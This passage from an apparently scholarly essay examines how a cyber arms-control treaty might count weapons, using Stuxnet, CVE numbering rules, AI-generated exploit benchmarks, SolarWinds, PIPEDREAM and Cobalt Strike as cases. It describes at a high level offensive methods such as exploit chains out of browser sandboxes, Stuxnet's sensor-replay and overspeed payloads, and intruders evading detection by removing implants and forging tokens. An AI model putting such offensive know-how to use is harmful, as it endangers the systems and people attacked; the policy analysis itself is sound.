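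Analysts also disagree about where families begin and end. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compared two ways of labelling the same 1,196 malicious files, one based on pattern-matching rules and the other on the combined verdicts of antivirus products. Only three family names appeared in both sets of labels. Each family under the pattern rules corresponded on average to 4.2 families under the antivirus labels, perhaps because the antivirus labels were for sub-families. If so, neither system was wrong, but a state could be counted as having one weapon or four depending on which labels were used.

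Some of the disorder is just inconsistent naming. For example, antivirus products call the same family Andromeda, Gamarue or Wauchos (*MalDICT*, 2023). A majority vote among products does not solve the problem. *MOTIF* (2021) tested such a vote on 3,095 files whose families were already known. The vote gave the right family for 1,178 files, a wrong one for 719 and no clear majority for the other 1,198. Antivirus companies have little reason to do better, because their customers want them to stop malware, not classify it. According to *ClarAVy* (2025), products seem to use the name of one North Korean tool, NukeSped, as a catch-all for malware linked to that country.

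Treaty parties could avoid much of this by maintaining one careful catalogue. Malpedia, run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, is organised by family, and on 9 November 2026 its curators added one family and updated eight others. There is also evidence that families reflect real differences in code. Plohmann's *Classification, Characterization, and Contextualization of Windows Malware* compared code across the catalogue and found that, apart from borrowed software libraries, families seldom share code unless somebody leaked the source code or the families were already known to be related. Those libraries make up 15 to 20 percent of a typical program.

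Those exceptions include the state-built tools that would matter most in a treaty. According to The Hacker News (2026), Stuxnet's architecture later became the foundation of Duqu, a program for stealing information. Stuxnet's earliest known version also shares a code platform with Flame, another sophisticated piece of malware. Grouping these programs by their underlying code might put Stuxnet, a sabotage tool, in the same family as Duqu, while grouping them by payload would separate them.

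### Three parts of a weapon

Another approach is to take the program apart and count one of its components. Herr, in *PrEP*, proposed classifying malware by the pieces of code that constitute it, and Herr and Rosenzweig developed the idea. The name stands for the three parts:

- The *propagation method* carries the code to its target. It may be an email attachment, an infected website, a USB stick or a network of hijacked computers.
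- The *exploits* let the code into a system, let it run there or give it the powers of an administrator.
- The *payload* deletes files, changes the settings of a machine or does whatever else the attacker wants.

Herr and Rosenzweig count a program as malware only if it has a propagation method, an exploit and a payload, and as a weapon only if the payload is also destructive. They compare the three parts to the stock, barrel and ammunition of a gun. Their test case is Metasploit, a popular free toolkit that security companies use to break into their clients' systems with permission. It contains many exploits and some harmless payloads, but under this definition it is not even malware, because nobody has packaged it with a propagation method.

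The model is useful for deciding what qualifies as a weapon, but it doesn't settle how to count weapons. Suppose a military service stores two destructive payloads, three exploits and ten propagation methods on separate servers. An official could defend declaring no weapons, because the model requires all three kinds of part and nobody has combined them yet. The official could also defend declaring two weapons by counting payloads, fifteen by counting every part, or sixty by counting the possible combinations, if every part works with every other.

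A count of zero is the most worrying, because a program can be assembled very late. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* gives the time between a version's compilation, when its makers turned the source code into a working program, and its first recorded infection. The median was 26 days and the shortest was 12 hours, so an inspector who could count only finished programs might have had half a day to find one.

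Malware also differs from guns because the same part can be in several programs at once, while a barrel can be in only one gun at a time. Suppose the service combines one payload with ten propagation methods. If it builds ten programs, one for each method, each has all three parts and would seem to be a weapon. If it puts all ten methods in one program, it has one weapon with the same reach. A treaty that counted complete programs would therefore give the service a reason to bundle its methods.

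Herr and Rosenzweig might argue that the payload is the natural unit to count. They describe exploits as highly interchangeable, whereas a payload is harder to adapt because it is written for a narrow range of effects. Reinhold and Reuter instead see the unique core of a cyber weapon as knowledge of the target's vulnerabilities and the code tailored to exploit them. In their view, attackers can reuse an old payload by combining it with new exploits. Both pairs agree that weapons have interchangeable parts, but they disagree about which part makes one weapon different from another.

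### Stuxnet counted seven ways

Security companies and independent analysts have studied Stuxnet in unusual detail, so it shows how far apart the counts can be even when much of the evidence is public. The centrifuges at Natanz depended on industrial controllers, small computers that open valves and set the speed of motors. Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers that are usually not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to travel by USB stick, over local networks or inside engineers' project files. When it reached a computer with the Siemens programming software, it replaced the file the software uses to communicate with the controllers. It could then add its own instructions and hide them from anyone who checked.

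Stuxnet's older payload attacked the valves. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room in a loop. It then closed valves so that uranium gas kept entering some centrifuges but could not leave, which raised the pressure. The newer payload drove the centrifuges from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and then sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which the rotors vibrate and can break.

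The newer versions still contained the valve payload, but it no longer ran. Because the two attacks used different controllers and worked independently, Langner concluded that "Stuxnet is not really one weapon, but two" (quoted in Schneier 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). One could also count three, since Symantec found that the speed payload came in two almost identical forms, one for motor drives made in Finland and the other for drives made in Iran.

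Analysts have found more versions of Stuxnet over time. In February 2011 Symantec had three, compiled in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. *Stuxnet 0.5 The Missing Link*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, added version 0.5, which was in circulation by November 2007, and reports that other versions exist but nobody has recovered them. The last two versions differ very little; one change postponed the date when Stuxnet would stop spreading by USB stick. Version 0.5, by contrast, spread only through infected Siemens project files, and its code was different enough to suggest that other developers had worked on it.

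The table takes most of its figures from Symantec, and those for versions and propagation techniques from McDonald and colleagues.

| Unit | Count | Another defensible count |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 campaign against Natanz | 3 waves of attack in 2009 and 2010, or 10 initial infections |
| Payloads | 2 | 3, with the two forms of the speed payload separate |
| Previously unknown vulnerabilities | 3 | 4 that Microsoft had not yet patched |
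| Versions | 4 recovered | 3, with March and April 2010 as one |
| Propagation techniques | 8 across all versions | 1 in version 0.5 |
| Files | 3,280 collected by February 2011 | More, since nobody collected every copy |
| Infected machines | About 100,000 by September 2010 | About 60,000 in Iran |

The usual count of vulnerabilities is four, but a security magazine had described one of them in April 2009, before the makers compiled the first version known to use it. The count of eight propagation techniques excludes two that only updated existing copies. The count of machines includes only those that reached the attackers' servers.

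Here is how each unit does on the five tests for a unit of count. The results are for Stuxnet and would often be worse for other malware.

| Unit | Boundary | Persistence | Distinguishable | Identification before use | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Payloads | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Vulnerabilities | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
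| Versions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Propagation techniques | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Files | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Infected machines | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Files and machines have the clearest boundaries. Vulnerabilities are also fairly easy to count because the industry gives them catalogue numbers. The number of payloads, versions or propagation techniques depends on how finely they are divided by the analyst, who can also count the same operation as one campaign or ten separate infections.

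Files are not very persistent, and Stuxnet made this worse by adding a record of each infection to its own file, so the copy on the tenth machine in a chain differed from the copy on the ninth. Versions are easier to follow because they contain version numbers. Payloads are recognisable too. Analysts could match the valve attack in version 0.5 with the dormant code in later versions, although the developers had moved to a different code platform. Techniques also stay recognisable from one version to the next, but a vulnerability loses its value as users install the patch, and infections disappear as owners clean their machines. The operation kept its target while its payload and methods of delivery changed.

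Once analysts understood the payloads, they could easily distinguish them from legitimate software. The valve payload looked for groups of 164 devices, the number of centrifuges in one of Natanz's cascades, which no legitimate program would do. Analysts could also distinguish the versions, files and machines that contained the payloads. The propagation techniques, the vulnerabilities and the operation were not distinctive. Ordinary programs also copy files to USB sticks and shared folders, security testers can use the same vulnerabilities, and spies can run much the same operation.

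Identification before use was possible only in principle. Somebody submitted Stuxnet 0.5 to VirusTotal in 2007, but Langner writes that no antivirus company understood what it was. Analysts recognised it only after they had found later versions and knew what to look for. An inspector with the code, plenty of time and a good knowledge of centrifuge plants might have done better, so most units get a "partly". But infected machines do not exist until the attacker releases the program, and an operation is mostly a plan before then.

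No unit scores well on comparability. The March 2010 version of Stuxnet caused 69 percent of the infections that Symantec could trace, although the April version was almost the same program. The number of infected machines is a poor measure of damage. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of Stuxnet, but most of the 100,000 infected computers had nothing to do with centrifuges. Payloads are rated "partly" comparable because a treaty could at least distinguish those that wreck machinery from those that delete files.

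### Could a treaty simply stipulate the answer?

A cyber treaty could count each destructive payload for one type of target as one weapon, regardless of how it reaches the target or how many copies exist. Payloads do best on the five tests, and New START similarly counted a missile's first stage as the missile. Negotiators could adopt this rule without settling how many weapons Stuxnet really was, just as they agreed in New START to count each bomber as one warhead, whatever its actual load.

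This seems the best reply to the whole objection, but the parties would have to settle several matters that the bomber rule did not raise. They would have to define a type of target. The speed payload counts as two weapons if each make of motor drive is a type, whereas everything in Stuxnet counts as one weapon if the type is the uranium enrichment plant. They would also have to agree on how much a programmer could change in a payload before it became a new one.

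Some malware contains code that does not run. In the later versions of Stuxnet, a missing function kept the valve payload from working. Symantec studied this code in 2011 and thought it looked unfinished. Version 0.5 later showed that the attackers had built the valve attack years earlier, and Langner thinks they carelessly failed to remove the leftover code. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether to count such code as a weapon under construction, a retired weapon or nothing. START I could require a state to blow up a silo before removing it from the count, but inspectors who watch a state delete a payload cannot confirm that no other copy exists.

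Another advantage of the bomber rule was that nobody could combine two bombers into one, whereas programmers merge and split software all the time. If a treaty counts programs, a state can put ten payloads in one program and choose among them with a setting. If it counts payloads, the state can write one general payload that takes its instructions from separate data files, and declare only the payload. Stuxnet's developers rearranged their code considerably even though they had no treaty to evade. According to Symantec, the main file contained ten embedded components in June 2009 and thirteen in March 2010, although the newer version was smaller. The developers had dropped one large component and moved at least some of its functions into a much smaller one.

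Splitting a payload can also hide its purpose. The valve attack relied on a block of data that specified which devices to control. In 2011 Symantec had nearly all the rest of the code but not that block, and could not determine what the attack would do to the equipment. McDonald and colleagues later found that version 0.5 built the block on the infected computer by reading the labels of valves and sensors in the plant's own project files. This part of the weapon therefore did not exist until the malware reached its target, so inspecting the attackers' servers could not have revealed it.

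Repackaging a payload may make a limit easy to evade, but it doesn't create a new payload. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers, and that they would have needed a copy of the plant's control equipment for testing. A cap on such payloads would limit something expensive to develop, and a state that opened its source code and test sites to inspectors would find the cap hard to evade. But the inspectors would have to read the code, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the payloads in a program without learning what the payloads do. New START's inspectors, by contrast, could count warheads under covers that hid their design.

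## Counting vulnerabilities and exploits

Exploits look like a more practical unit than payloads because people already buy and sell them individually. Herr and Rosenzweig call them the "most commodity-like component in malware" and cite a 2012 report of prices in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, with governments among the buyers. If buyers and sellers can agree on what counts as one exploit, treaty negotiators may be able to as well.

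No public register of exploits exists, but there is a long-running register of the flaws they use.

### How the CVE programme counts flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. It authorises organisations around the world to assign the identifiers. Many of these "numbering authorities" are makers of the affected software.

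The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect in their current version since 25 August 2026, include a rule for counting flaws. Two flaws should get two identifiers if they are "Independently Fixable", meaning that a programmer can repair one without repairing the other. Suppose the waterworks' remote-login software mishandles both overlong passwords and overlong user names. If both pass through the same faulty length check, one repair fixes both flaws and they share an identifier. If the programmers wrote a separate check for each, the flaws need two repairs and get two identifiers, though an attacker might not notice any difference.

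Under another rule, mistakes that do harm only in combination count as one vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Part of the code failed to check one end of a range of numbers, which was normally harmless. Another part would crash the machine in a situation that should never have arisen, but the missing check let an attacker create that situation. Correcting either mistake would presumably prevent the crash, but the rule implies a single identifier for both.

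The rules also settle some doubtful cases by convention. An authority that cannot tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should assign one identifier. If it cannot tell whether two products share the same faulty code, it should assign two. These defaults push the count in opposite directions, but they work and are no more arbitrary than counting a bomber as one warhead. In harder cases the authority uses its judgement, and authorities may later merge two identifiers or split one.

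This flexibility does little harm in a public catalogue. A wrong count causes some confusion until somebody disputes it, and nearly everyone involved wants the vulnerability fixed. Under a treaty, splitting one entry into two could put a state over its ceiling.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Once an authority assigns an identifier to a flaw, somebody must disclose the flaw publicly or the authority must withdraw the identifier. The product's maker usually gets the first chance to assign one, but a state with a secret exploit has to hide the flaw from the maker above all, which would repair it. The state may not be able to apply the counting rule even in private, because if it found the flaw without seeing the product's source code, it may not know how many repairs the flaw would need.

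Cryptography offers a partial way around the secrecy. Carlini and colleagues could not describe unpatched flaws, so they published hashes of documents describing some of their findings and promised to release the documents later, when readers can confirm that nobody has altered them. A state could likewise register fifty exploits as fifty hashes. But the hashes would not show whether two of the exploits used the same flaw, or whether the state had others it had not registered.

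### Several exploits for one flaw, several flaws for one attack

One flaw can support several exploits, for instance for different versions of a product, or for crashing a machine and for taking it over, so a count of flaws can differ from a count of exploits. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview attack a set of known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. It produced a working exploit 181 times, but this figure counts successful attempts, and the number of different exploits depends on how similar two exploits can be before they count as one. In a later test at the same company, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues had to remove duplicates using an AI model and manual inspection before reporting eight different exploits in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026).

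Conversely, one attack may need several flaws. Browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker may need one flaw to run code in the sandbox, another to get out, and a third to take control of the operating system. One of Mythos Preview's browser exploits chained four vulnerabilities. Under the CVE rules, these would count as four if programmers can repair each one separately. A military planner would more likely count one weapon, because no single flaw in such a chain gets the attacker to the target.

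The two counts can also change by different amounts. A state that knows three ways into a sandbox and two ways out has five flaws, which it can combine into six chains if every way in works with every way out. When the browser's maker repairs one of the ways out, the state loses one flaw but three chains.

It can be hard to tell which flaw an exploit uses, even with the exploit in hand. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) 898 real vulnerabilities and asked them to write an exploit for each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the targets, but in 90 cases it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. To detect this, the researchers had AI judges read the full record of each agent's work. Two judges disagreed on 19 of the 313 runs where both gave verdicts, and human reviewers decided those cases. A treaty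 inspector would be unlikely to get such a complete record of how a rival developed an exploit.

### EternalBlue in two attacks

A count of exploits can reveal little about the attacks they make possible, as the history of EternalBlue shows. EternalBlue uses a flaw in the Windows network file-sharing service. Security researchers widely attribute the exploit to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

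Xiao and colleagues note that WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out. It used EternalBlue to spread between machines, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya followed in June. It used the same exploit and also displayed a ransom demand, but its victims could not recover their data by paying. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

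A treaty that counted exploits would treat EternalBlue as one weapon, while one that counted payloads or operations would count two. NotPetya also contained a second leaked exploit and could spread with passwords it collected from infected machines, so it could reach computers that already had Microsoft's patch. A count of its exploits would miss one of the main reasons it did so much damage.

Once the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue, anyone could download it, so every state could have acquired one more exploit overnight. Negotiators might sensibly exempt published exploits from the ceiling, but that exemption would have covered EternalBlue before either attack took place.

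### The same code in a tester's hands

Metasploit, the free testing toolkit, has included a version of EternalBlue since 2017, so a consultant checking a hospital's network can have much the same code as the attackers. Herr and Rosenzweig call exploits the "ultimate dual use good". In their view, one can tell a malicious exploit from a legitimate one only when it is combined with a propagation method or a payload. They add that testers have good reason to collect as many ways of breaking in as they can, so a defender's collection may be as large as an attacker's.

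A treaty that counted every exploit, as START I counted look-alike missiles, would count those held by security-testing companies toward a country's limit. If the treaty exempted testers, a military unit could store its exploits with a testing team.

AI companies have made the problem larger. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that they had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and that software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities they had found. Anthropic was disclosing the flaws so that others could repair them, but under a treaty that counted known, unrepaired flaws, a private company would still have held a huge stockpile.

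### Exploits on demand

Ceilings on weapons are based on the assumption that weapons take time to make. AI has very quickly weakened that assumption for exploits. Early in 2026, Anthropic ran its Claude Opus 4.6 model several hundred times on flaws in Firefox, for about $4,000, and got a working exploit in only two cases. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun of that experiment.

Other tests had different starting points. In ExploitGym, each agent received a flaw, a description of it and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to gain access to a protected secret. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) used the same benchmark to test parallel agents built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Xiao and colleagues gave their models security updates for Windows. An attacker can compare such an update with the old version to work out what it repairs. *Open-weight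 AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) similarly used repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the largest project, in which an automated system searched the core of the Linux operating system for new flaws and found 948 that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the system built a working exploit for each.

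| Test | Model | Starting point | Working exploits | Approximate cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | 898 known flaws | 157 | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 898 known flaws | 120 | $260 |
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | GLM-5.3 | 869 known flaws | 157 | $116 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 Windows repairs | 8 | $2,000 |
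| Lee | GLM 5.3 | Unreleased Firefox repairs | Exploits for 6 releases | $1,000 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | Linux, flaws not given | 948 | $1,280 |

The first three rows count only exploits that used the assigned flaw, and the costs for GPT-5.5 and *DoGNAVY-Exploit* include failed attempts. These costs are not prices for the same product, because exploiting a known flaw in a test environment is much easier than finding and exploiting an unknown one in a well-defended system.

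Attackers outside the laboratory use AI too. In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw (Rowe 2026, *Google Reports a First*). In November, the company found an AI tool designed to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Finding a flaw doesn't necessarily take expertise any more. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, recounts using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites used. It took six hours.

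### What a ceiling on stored exploits would limit

A ceiling on missiles restrains a state in wartime because the state cannot build many more before the war ends. But a state might add to its exploits in less than a day, since Mythos Preview wrote its eight Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours. A state with a comparable model could comply with any ceiling by storing no exploits and still produce them when it wanted them. It could also delete its stock before an inspection and make a new one afterwards. A ceiling on exploits would therefore mostly restrain states without good models.

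Stored exploits would still have some value. An exploit derived from a published patch works only on machines that have not installed it, and a state that wants to attack a particular system at a particular time will prefer an exploit it has already tested. But a limit on stored exploits would be weak, because states could evade it by keeping the means to produce new ones.

A treaty that limited production instead, by banning the writing of exploits, would also stop much defensive work. OpenAI's system writes exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous, and it generated repairs for all 948. Attackers and defenders follow nearly the same process until they decide whether to report the flaw. A treaty could therefore require states to report the flaws they find within a fixed period. Carlini and colleagues, for example, promised to publish the documents behind their hashes within 135 days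 of reporting a flaw. A duty to report regulates conduct, so it doesn't need a unit of count, but an outsider would find it very hard to check whether a state had kept a flaw to itself.

The other possibility is to restrict the AI models that write exploits. Access controls can work while a company runs the model on its own computers. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward any exploit under default prompting. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and software developers. But these controls don't bind a state that has its own model, and they don't apply to open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four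 to seven months earlier. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. An exploit also costs only roughly $1,000 to produce, so making one doesn't require a facility like a missile factory that inspectors could watch.

A production limit would have to define which models it covers. It could at best slow the spread of the strongest models, and it would not establish how many exploits anyone has.

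### Are good exploits still scarce?

One reply is that most of these exploits would fail against a well-defended target, so the ones that matter are still scarce enough to count. Good evidence supports part of this. Wang and colleagues ran their main test with standard defences switched off. When they switched the defences on and repeated the successful attempts, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

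*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in November. It gave agents the old and repaired versions of 100 programs, without the source code. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, found the flaw in 88 cases and exploited it in 20. With common protections enabled, it succeeded again in only two of those 20. Some of the other results also cover only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues tested one component of Firefox, not the whole browser, and the Linux exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

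But unreleased models have done better against complete, heavily protected products. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux that an internal model developed over a few months. The attacks required little or no action by the victim. Lee's Firefox exploits, which came from a model that anyone can download, needed a single click.

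The reply therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Exploits against hardened targets are still much harder to produce than exploits in general, but their scarcity now depends partly on who has the best models. The states that have them are likely to be the ones whose arsenals a treaty would most need to limit. If open models keep catching up with closed ones within months, a ceiling negotiated over several years could be out of date before it took effect.

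The evidence also favours one side of the disagreement over which part makes one weapon different from another. It fits Herr and Rosenzweig's view that exploits are interchangeable, because an attacker who loses one can increasingly get another made. An exploit might get an intruder into the waterworks' computers, but stopping the pumps would still take a payload and some knowledge of the plant. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. A treaty that counted exploits would count a part of the attack that is rapidly becoming cheaper to replace.

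## Counting implants, frameworks and whole operations

Exploits are getting easy to replace, but an intruder can still need months to get into a particular foreign network or to build a toolkit for tampering with industrial machinery. A treaty might therefore do better to count something larger: the implants a state has in place, the frameworks it builds its tools from, or its operations as a whole.

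### One implant or 18,000

The hidden program at the waterworks could count as one tool or as thirty installations. The SolarWinds intrusion, revealed in December 2020, shows how much those two counts can differ and that "installation" can mean several things.

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the company and planted a program called SUNSPOT in the system that builds Orion from its source code. SUNSPOT added an implant, SUNBURST, to versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. The altered versions carried the company's digital signature, so they looked like ordinary updates.

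The intruders cared about only a few of the customers who received SUNBURST. According to CyOTE (2025), a research programme at the Idaho National Laboratory, they used SUNBURST to send those customers further malware such as TEARDROP. TEARDROP loaded a customised copy of Beacon, the implant from the commercial testing product Cobalt Strike. The extra implant helped the intruders keep their access and made defenders less likely to find SUNBURST.

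The *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued in January 2021 by the cybersecurity agency CISA and three other American agencies, put the number of affected customers at about 18,000. The agencies believed that the intruders had gone further with only "a much smaller number", including fewer than ten federal agencies. In February the White House adviser Anne Neuberger gave that smaller number as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, MeriTalk reported. Both figures seem roughly right, though the first is more than 150 times the second.

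SolarWinds later explained the gap. The 18,000 were customers who had downloaded an affected version, but some never installed it, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the intruders. Of the rest, only a very small proportion had contact with the intruders' control server. The company estimated from a sample of DNS data (records of computers looking up internet addresses) that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, but the government's figure was similar. Early reports had put the number of breached organisations at more than 250, according to SecurityWeek. An American official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US pins SolarWinds cyberattack on Russian intelligence agency* counted computers instead, saying that Russia could have spied on or disrupted more than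 16,000 systems.

A treaty that counted installations would have to specify which of these stages counts. The American and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If every downloaded copy counted, Russia would have had up to 18,000 implants, nearly all of which it ignored. If only the exploited copies counted, it would have had about 100, but it could have raised that number quickly without planting anything new. New START capped empty launchers to prevent this kind of breakout. If spying tools are not weapons, as Herr and Rosenzweig hold, the right figure might be zero, because the agencies believed the intruders were only gathering intelligence.

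The intruders could hardly have declared an accurate total, since SolarWinds' customers decided whether and where to install the update. Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems*, describe the same problem in weapons that spread by themselves. They distinguish the weapon from its instances, the copies running on individual machines. Each instance attacks other machines and leaves a new instance on every one it breaks into. Attackers usually set no upper limit on the number of instances when they lack accurate information about the targets or the route to them. They can set one by giving each instance a counter that falls with every copy it makes, or by having instances delete themselves after a certain time. A state could use such counters to stay under a ceiling, but other states would have to trust that it had done so.

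Baiardi and Sammartino also explain why one installation may matter much more than another. An implant can arrive without a payload and send back a description of the machine, which the attacker uses to choose a payload to install. The attacker can also replace the implant's other parts once it is in place. An inspector who found the implant might therefore know little about what it could do a few days later. The same payload may also be a serious weapon in a factory's control system but only a nuisance in an online shop.

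An intruder can also keep full access to a network after removing every implant, so an inspector who searched for implants might find none. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods. Its entry *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) records that the SolarWinds intruders routinely removed their tools, including custom backdoors, once they had remote access. They could then log in with stolen passwords or forge the digital tokens that cloud services accept as proof of identity.

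A limit on implants would also be hard to verify because an implant sits in somebody else's computer and is useful only until its victim finds it. If a state told a rival where its implants were, the rival would delete them, but if it declared only a total, nobody could check the figure. New START's inspectors, by contrast, could examine a missile on its owner's territory and leave it as they had found it.

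### Weapon, factory or licensed product

Counting frameworks would avoid these problems with installations, because a state might have only a few frameworks and would keep them on its own computers. It would also mean counting something that takes a lot of skilled work to build.

In April 2022 American agencies warned of a toolkit for attacking industrial controllers. The security company Dragos calls it PIPEDREAM, and another, Mandiant, calls it INCONTROLLER. CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* describes what the toolkit's modules can do once an intruder is inside an industrial network. ("APT" means skilled, persistent intruders, and "ICS/SCADA" means industrial control systems.) Some modules find controllers made by Schneider Electric, try passwords on them, or crash them until somebody restarts them and restores their settings. Others load malicious code onto controllers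 made by Omron. The operator works from a console that imitates the device's own interface, so people with modest skills can do what would otherwise take an expert.

Dragos judged with high confidence that nobody had yet used PIPEDREAM to disrupt or destroy anything, and called the case a rare chance to analyse such a capability before its makers used it. PIPEDREAM is therefore better evidence than Stuxnet that outsiders can recognise a cyber weapon before an attack, though recognising it during one may be harder. Dragos' *CHERNOVITE’s PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* explains that the malware relies on the controllers' built-in functions rather than on flaws in them. According to CISA, one of PIPEDREAM's scans is the standard one that engineers' computers use to find Schneider controllers.

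Security firms divide the toolkit differently. Mandiant (2022) names three main tools that attackers could use "independently or together", and also lists an exploit for a motherboard driver and a program for command and reconnaissance. Dragos names five components, and Forescout's *Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER report* matches three of them to Mandiant's main tools.

| What counts as one | Count for PIPEDREAM |
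|---|---|
| The whole toolkit | 1 |
| A tool for one kind of industrial device (CISA), or a main tool (Mandiant) | 3 |
| Any tool that CISA describes, including the one for the motherboard driver | 4 |
| A component (Dragos) | 5 |

These people agree on what the code does, so more technical evidence would not settle how many weapons to count. Dragos warns that there could be more modules for other manufacturers' equipment, in which case every count except the first might be too low.

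If PIPEDREAM's makers wrote a module for a third manufacturer's controllers, a count of frameworks would stay at one even though the toolkit threatened more factories. A count of modules would rise by one, but it would be a poor measure of the added danger. Dragos thinks the existing functions could work on hundreds of different controllers. A new module might therefore add little danger, while the makers might extend an old one to a whole industry without changing the count.

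A framework can change considerably and still be counted as one item, as BlackEnergy was. According to MITRE ATT&CK, it dates from 2007 or earlier and began as a toolkit for building networks of hijacked computers that could flood websites with traffic. It later supported various plug-ins. In 2015 the Russian group Sandworm used BlackEnergy 3, along with a disk-wiping program, in an attack on the Ukrainian power grid. ATT&CK still has a single entry for BlackEnergy, covering versions 2 and 3, although it gives the ransomware Akira and its second version separate entries.

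Negotiators could follow START I and attribute a number of weapons to each framework, perhaps three for PIPEDREAM because it has tools for three kinds of industrial device. But START I relied on observable flight tests to check its numbers. A programmer can test a new module on a controller in private, so the other side would have no reason to revise the number.

It is also unclear whether a framework is a weapon. An attacker has to get PIPEDREAM into the industrial network first, and Mandiant expects that the attacker would use additional tools. Herr and Rosenzweig's definition requires a propagation method, so on a strict reading PIPEDREAM might not even count as malware, although Mandiant thought it capable of physical destruction.

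A factory is a better comparison in some ways, since a framework's owner uses it to assemble tools for particular targets. A limit on missile factories could restrain a state because each factory can make only so many missiles a year. A framework has no such limit on output, and its owner can copy it for free, so a state allowed one framework could equip every hacker it employs.

Cobalt Strike is even harder to classify because it is a commercial product, which security testers license to imitate an intruder in a client's network. Intruders also use it widely, often in unlicensed copies. MITRE ATT&CK records its use in the SolarWinds espionage and in a five-day ransomware intrusion by unidentified attackers. Counting licences would be simple, since the seller knows its customers, but it would mostly count testing companies and miss the pirated copies. Counting copies would bring back the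 problems of counting files and installations. And if a state customises Beacon, Cobalt Strike's implant, and writes its own loader for it, as the SolarWinds intruders did, somebody has to decide whether the result is a commercial product, a new weapon or two separate tools.

### Where an operation begins and ends

If tools are hard to count, a treaty might instead count the operations that use them. ATT&CK helps show what this would involve, because it lists campaigns separately from software and groups. A campaign is close to an operation as the term is used here.

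| Category | What ATT&CK includes in it | Example from SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Custom or commercial code, open-source programs, operating system utilities and other tools | SUNBURST, TEARDROP, Cobalt Strike |
| Group | A cluster of activity that analysts track under a common name | APT29, attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| Campaign | Intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives | SolarWinds Compromise |

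These categories differ as a rifle, a regiment and a battle do, and no formula converts a count of one into a count of another. APT29 also conducted other campaigns, including Operation Ghost, which began in 2013. Unrelated groups can use the same software in their campaigns, and a single campaign can involve several groups. An ATT&CK entry reproduced by the security firm Glexia describes a July 2025 campaign against Microsoft's SharePoint servers that included a ransomware gang and two espionage groups using the same flaws. The software category also includes tools that aren't weapons, such as an ordinary Windows command for scheduling tasks.

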